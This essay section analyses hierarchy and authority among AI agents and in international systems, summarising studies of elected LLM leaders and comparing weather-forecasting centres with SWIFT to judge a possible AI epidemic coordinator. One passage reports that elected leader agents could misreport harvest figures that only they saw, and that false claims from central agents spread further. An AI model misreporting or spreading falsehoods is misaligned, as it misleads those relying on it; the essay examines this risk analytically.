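Language-model agents can also avoid fixed positions. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents invented new roles for each task. A group of 64 agents used about 5,000 role names, more than half of them only once, and organized itself into no more than two layers.

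*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes early signs of rank among agents, but the experiments were too small to show whether the same agents would keep leading. The designers had also given the agents followers, visible scores and a ranking, which may have created the hierarchy. A federation that published a league table of its members' AIs might have the same effect.

### Inherited rank and elected leaders

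Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, studied much simpler agents that gather food, reproduce and die. The agents look for food in groups of three, and one becomes the speaker. More capable agents are more likely to become the speaker, and the rule that sets their chances can magnify small differences in ability. If the rule's sensitivity is set to 1, an agent with an ability of 101 grouped with two agents with abilities of 100 will become the speaker about 58 percent of the time.

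Simulated children inherit most of their ability from the stronger parent. Parents with abilities of 100 and 110 have a child with 109.5, before any random mutation. Mao and Tino ran the simulation 20 times for each combination of settings, with 30,000 steps in each run. They then scored the pattern of who followed whom. A score of 0 means perfectly ordered layers, and a score of about 1 means no order.

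When mutations typically changed ability by 0.1 or less, the score stayed above 0.9 and no stable hierarchy formed. When they changed it by 1 or more, stable layers usually formed, with scores below 0.45. These changes are small compared with the agents' average starting ability of 100. The differences between agents at the start mattered less than the new differences that mutations kept adding.

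The paper describes a loop in which leading reinforces an agent's standing, but in this version standing is inborn ability, which never changes. An advantage can grow only over generations, as abler agents have more children. The model is therefore about inherited rank, and it is of little use for understanding officials who become powerful by holding office, like the party leaders Michels described. A closer parallel for AI would be developers who keep building new systems from whichever existing one others consult most.

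Elections can stop leaders from becoming permanent. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of 8 or 20 language-model agents harvest a shared resource for up to six cycles. What they left grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a limit. If they left too little, the simulation ended.

Some groups had no leader, some had a permanent one, and some held an election every cycle. In the elections, four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed policies, and the other agents voted. The winner could not enforce the policy, because each agent decided privately how much to take.

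Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders had 55.4 percent higher welfare, measured by total harvest, than groups without leaders, and they survived 128.6 percent longer. Compared with groups that had permanent leaders, their welfare was 16.7 percent higher and they survived about 35.5 percent longer. The leaderless groups also lacked a common policy and a leader's report on the harvest, which may explain part of the difference between them and the groups with elected leaders.

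The averages for permanent leaders also hide large differences. The table shows results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents whose instructions encouraged honesty. An equality score of 1 means every agent harvested the same amount.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent leader who cares about the group | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
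| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

A good permanent leader did better than elected ones, and a bad one did worse than no leader. Elections helped mainly by keeping groups from being stuck with a bad leader. This supports the condition that authority should be revocable, even though that may sacrifice some performance when the leader is good.

Elected leaders were still hard to check. Right after the harvest, only the leader saw how much each agent had taken, and it could misreport the figures. Losing candidates also kept some influence. In groups with more self-interested candidates, these candidates won fewer votes than those who cared about the group but were more prominent in discussions.

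In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents chose whom to consult. Concentrating attention on a few agents improved the group's accuracy when the most prominent agents were also the most reliable. But a false claim from a central agent reached more of the network than one from an agent at the edge.

### How weather centres divide the work

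For decades, weather forecasting has used a hierarchy based largely on competence. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency with more than 190 members, coordinates three levels of forecasting centres. Global centres run computer models of the whole atmosphere, and regional centres specialize in particular areas or hazards. National weather services add local knowledge and issue warnings to the public.

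When a cyclone approaches Mozambique, global centres predict how the surrounding atmosphere will move. A regional centre on the French island of Réunion forecasts the cyclone's path and strength. Mozambique's weather service then decides what warnings to issue, and the forecasters in Réunion cannot order anyone in Mozambique to evacuate.

The system took shape in the 1960s with world centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne, so the two main Cold War rivals each ran part of it. In 1995, members agreed to exchange essential weather data free of charge and without restrictions, and in 2021 they widened that commitment.

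The members are far from equal, and many countries cannot afford to run a global model and depend on those that can. But they can compare forecasts from several centres and check them against the next day's weather to see which was best. AI is making the global level easier to replace, because an AI weather model can produce a global forecast in minutes on a single machine. The model still needs a detailed estimate of current conditions, which large centres prepare from observations worldwide.

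### How a payment network became a weapon

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but doesn't hold or move the money. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded it as a cooperative in Belgium, partly because they feared a single American bank might control international messaging. It now connects more than 11,000 institutions.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such a network can give governments power that its founders never intended. Large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A bank choosing between a network of 1,000 banks and one of 100 would usually join the larger one, making that network more attractive to the next bank.

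A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Governments have used SWIFT in both ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States used SWIFT's data to find organizations funding terrorist groups. In 2012, the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks as part of the campaign against Iran's nuclear program, according to Lawfare.

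Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies can use both effects in financial messaging as long as they agree. But agreement may not be necessary. In 2018, Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran over European objections, and France's finance minister complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet." SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks that November, apparently because of the threat of American penalties. In 2022, the allies agreed, and SWIFT disconnected several large Russian banks after the invasion of Ukraine.

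The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had been more optimistic about global networks. They expected several hubs to limit the dominance of any one country, and imbalances to shrink over time. Weather forecasting fits this view fairly well, since the number of global centres has grown. Financial messaging doesn't, because the alternatives to SWIFT that China and Russia have built connect far fewer banks.

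### Applying the working test

The table applies the four conditions for a functional hierarchy to both systems.

| Condition | Weather centres | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to the task | Mostly met: centres supply forecasts, and national services decide on warnings | Not met: governments have used a messaging service for investigations and sanctions |
| Contestable | Met: forecasters can compare several models with the actual weather | Partly met: a bank can challenge sanctions in court, but it may lose its connection first |
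| Revocable | Partly met: a country can switch to another centre's forecasts, but few can run the whole system alone | Weakly met: a bank can leave, but would lose easy contact with most other banks |
| Not transferable to other matters | Mostly met so far | Not met: the threat of disconnection has become a tool in disputes over nuclear programs and war |

SWIFT still does its original job well, and many people would defend how governments have used it. Cutting off a bank that finances terrorism or an invasion may be right. But the test is whether authority has stayed within the task, so a hierarchy can stop being functional even when its new powers serve a good purpose.

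Engels and Michels had described how a servant can become a master, but SWIFT's operators didn't seize this power for themselves. Outside governments imposed their goals on the organization. A vaccine coordinator with modest and honest staff could become a means of coercion in the same way if the country hosting its computers or warehouses chose to use them as leverage.

### Lessons from other international bodies

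In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on broader evidence from trade, climate and other international bodies to decide whether one organization should govern AI. Their question was about regulating AI rather than using it to coordinate other tasks, but the problems overlap.

A strong central body can influence matters outside its field without threatening anyone. Countries negotiating environmental treaties have left out trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. A powerful vaccine coordinator might affect border policy in the same way, as governments tried to anticipate its decisions. The working test would have difficulty detecting this influence because nobody would have given an order.

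Having no central body can also do harm. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No authority was responsible for reconciling the ozone rules with climate policy, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict. A coordinator that compared the plans of different bodies might have caught it sooner.

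Central bodies tend to be slow to set up and change. Nineteen countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 needed 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the number of parties alone doesn't explain the delay. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. An AI could draft compromises faster, but governments would still have to accept them.

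A single body also gives companies and governments one obvious target to influence. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But a collection of smaller bodies can favor the powerful too, because rich countries can afford to send experts to every meeting and can move a dispute to a friendlier organization. Developed countries did this with intellectual property, moving it out of the UN's trade and development conference and eventually into the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. A federation with many overlapping coordinators might have the same problem.

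Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of a central body matter more than centralization itself, and that locking in a bad design could be worse than having no central body. They suggest regular renegotiation and clauses that make powers expire. They also warn that the real obstacle may be rivalry between states, which a new organization could reproduce.

### Which differences mattered most

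Weather forecasting and financial messaging both depend on a few large centres, so that dependence cannot explain why their outcomes differed. SWIFT's member banks own it and founded it partly to avoid American control, but the United States still gained power over it, so user ownership is not enough to prevent this.

The subject matter explains some of the difference, but less than it may seem. During the Second World War, governments kept weather reports secret because the reports could help enemy bombers. Countries share weather information today because they find it worthwhile, and the exchange depends on that continuing.

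Excluding a member could harm the remaining members more in weather forecasting than in SWIFT. SWIFT can disconnect one country's banks while most others continue as before. If the weather centres cut off a large country, they would risk losing its observations, which would make everyone's forecasts worse. The excluded country could still get many forecasts from public sources.

The other is whether a government has the legal power to order an exclusion. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging with the internet. American law let Washington demand information from internet companies, but Washington lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other states out of the network. The comparison is especially useful because the United States was dominant in both networks, although they differ in other ways.

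The combination of easy exclusion and a government able to order it probably explains the outcomes best. Having several global weather centres also helps, because a refusal by any one of them does less harm. Two main cases cannot prove this, and the weather system might look less secure if its largest members stopped sharing data in a crisis.

An AI coordinator for epidemics would both issue outbreak warnings and control vaccine doses. The warnings would resemble weather forecasts, since every member would benefit from the others' observations and could compare rival predictions. Control of doses would be more like SWIFT, because the coordinator could withhold a shipment from one country and still supply the rest. Members could therefore share warnings fairly freely but keep doses and manufacturing contracts in several countries, so that no single government could order a cut-off.

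The AI models may need the same protection. The June 2026 US order restricting Anthropic's models used legal authority over a supplier, much as governments have done with SWIFT. A coordinator that passed every part of the test could still lose its models to such an order.
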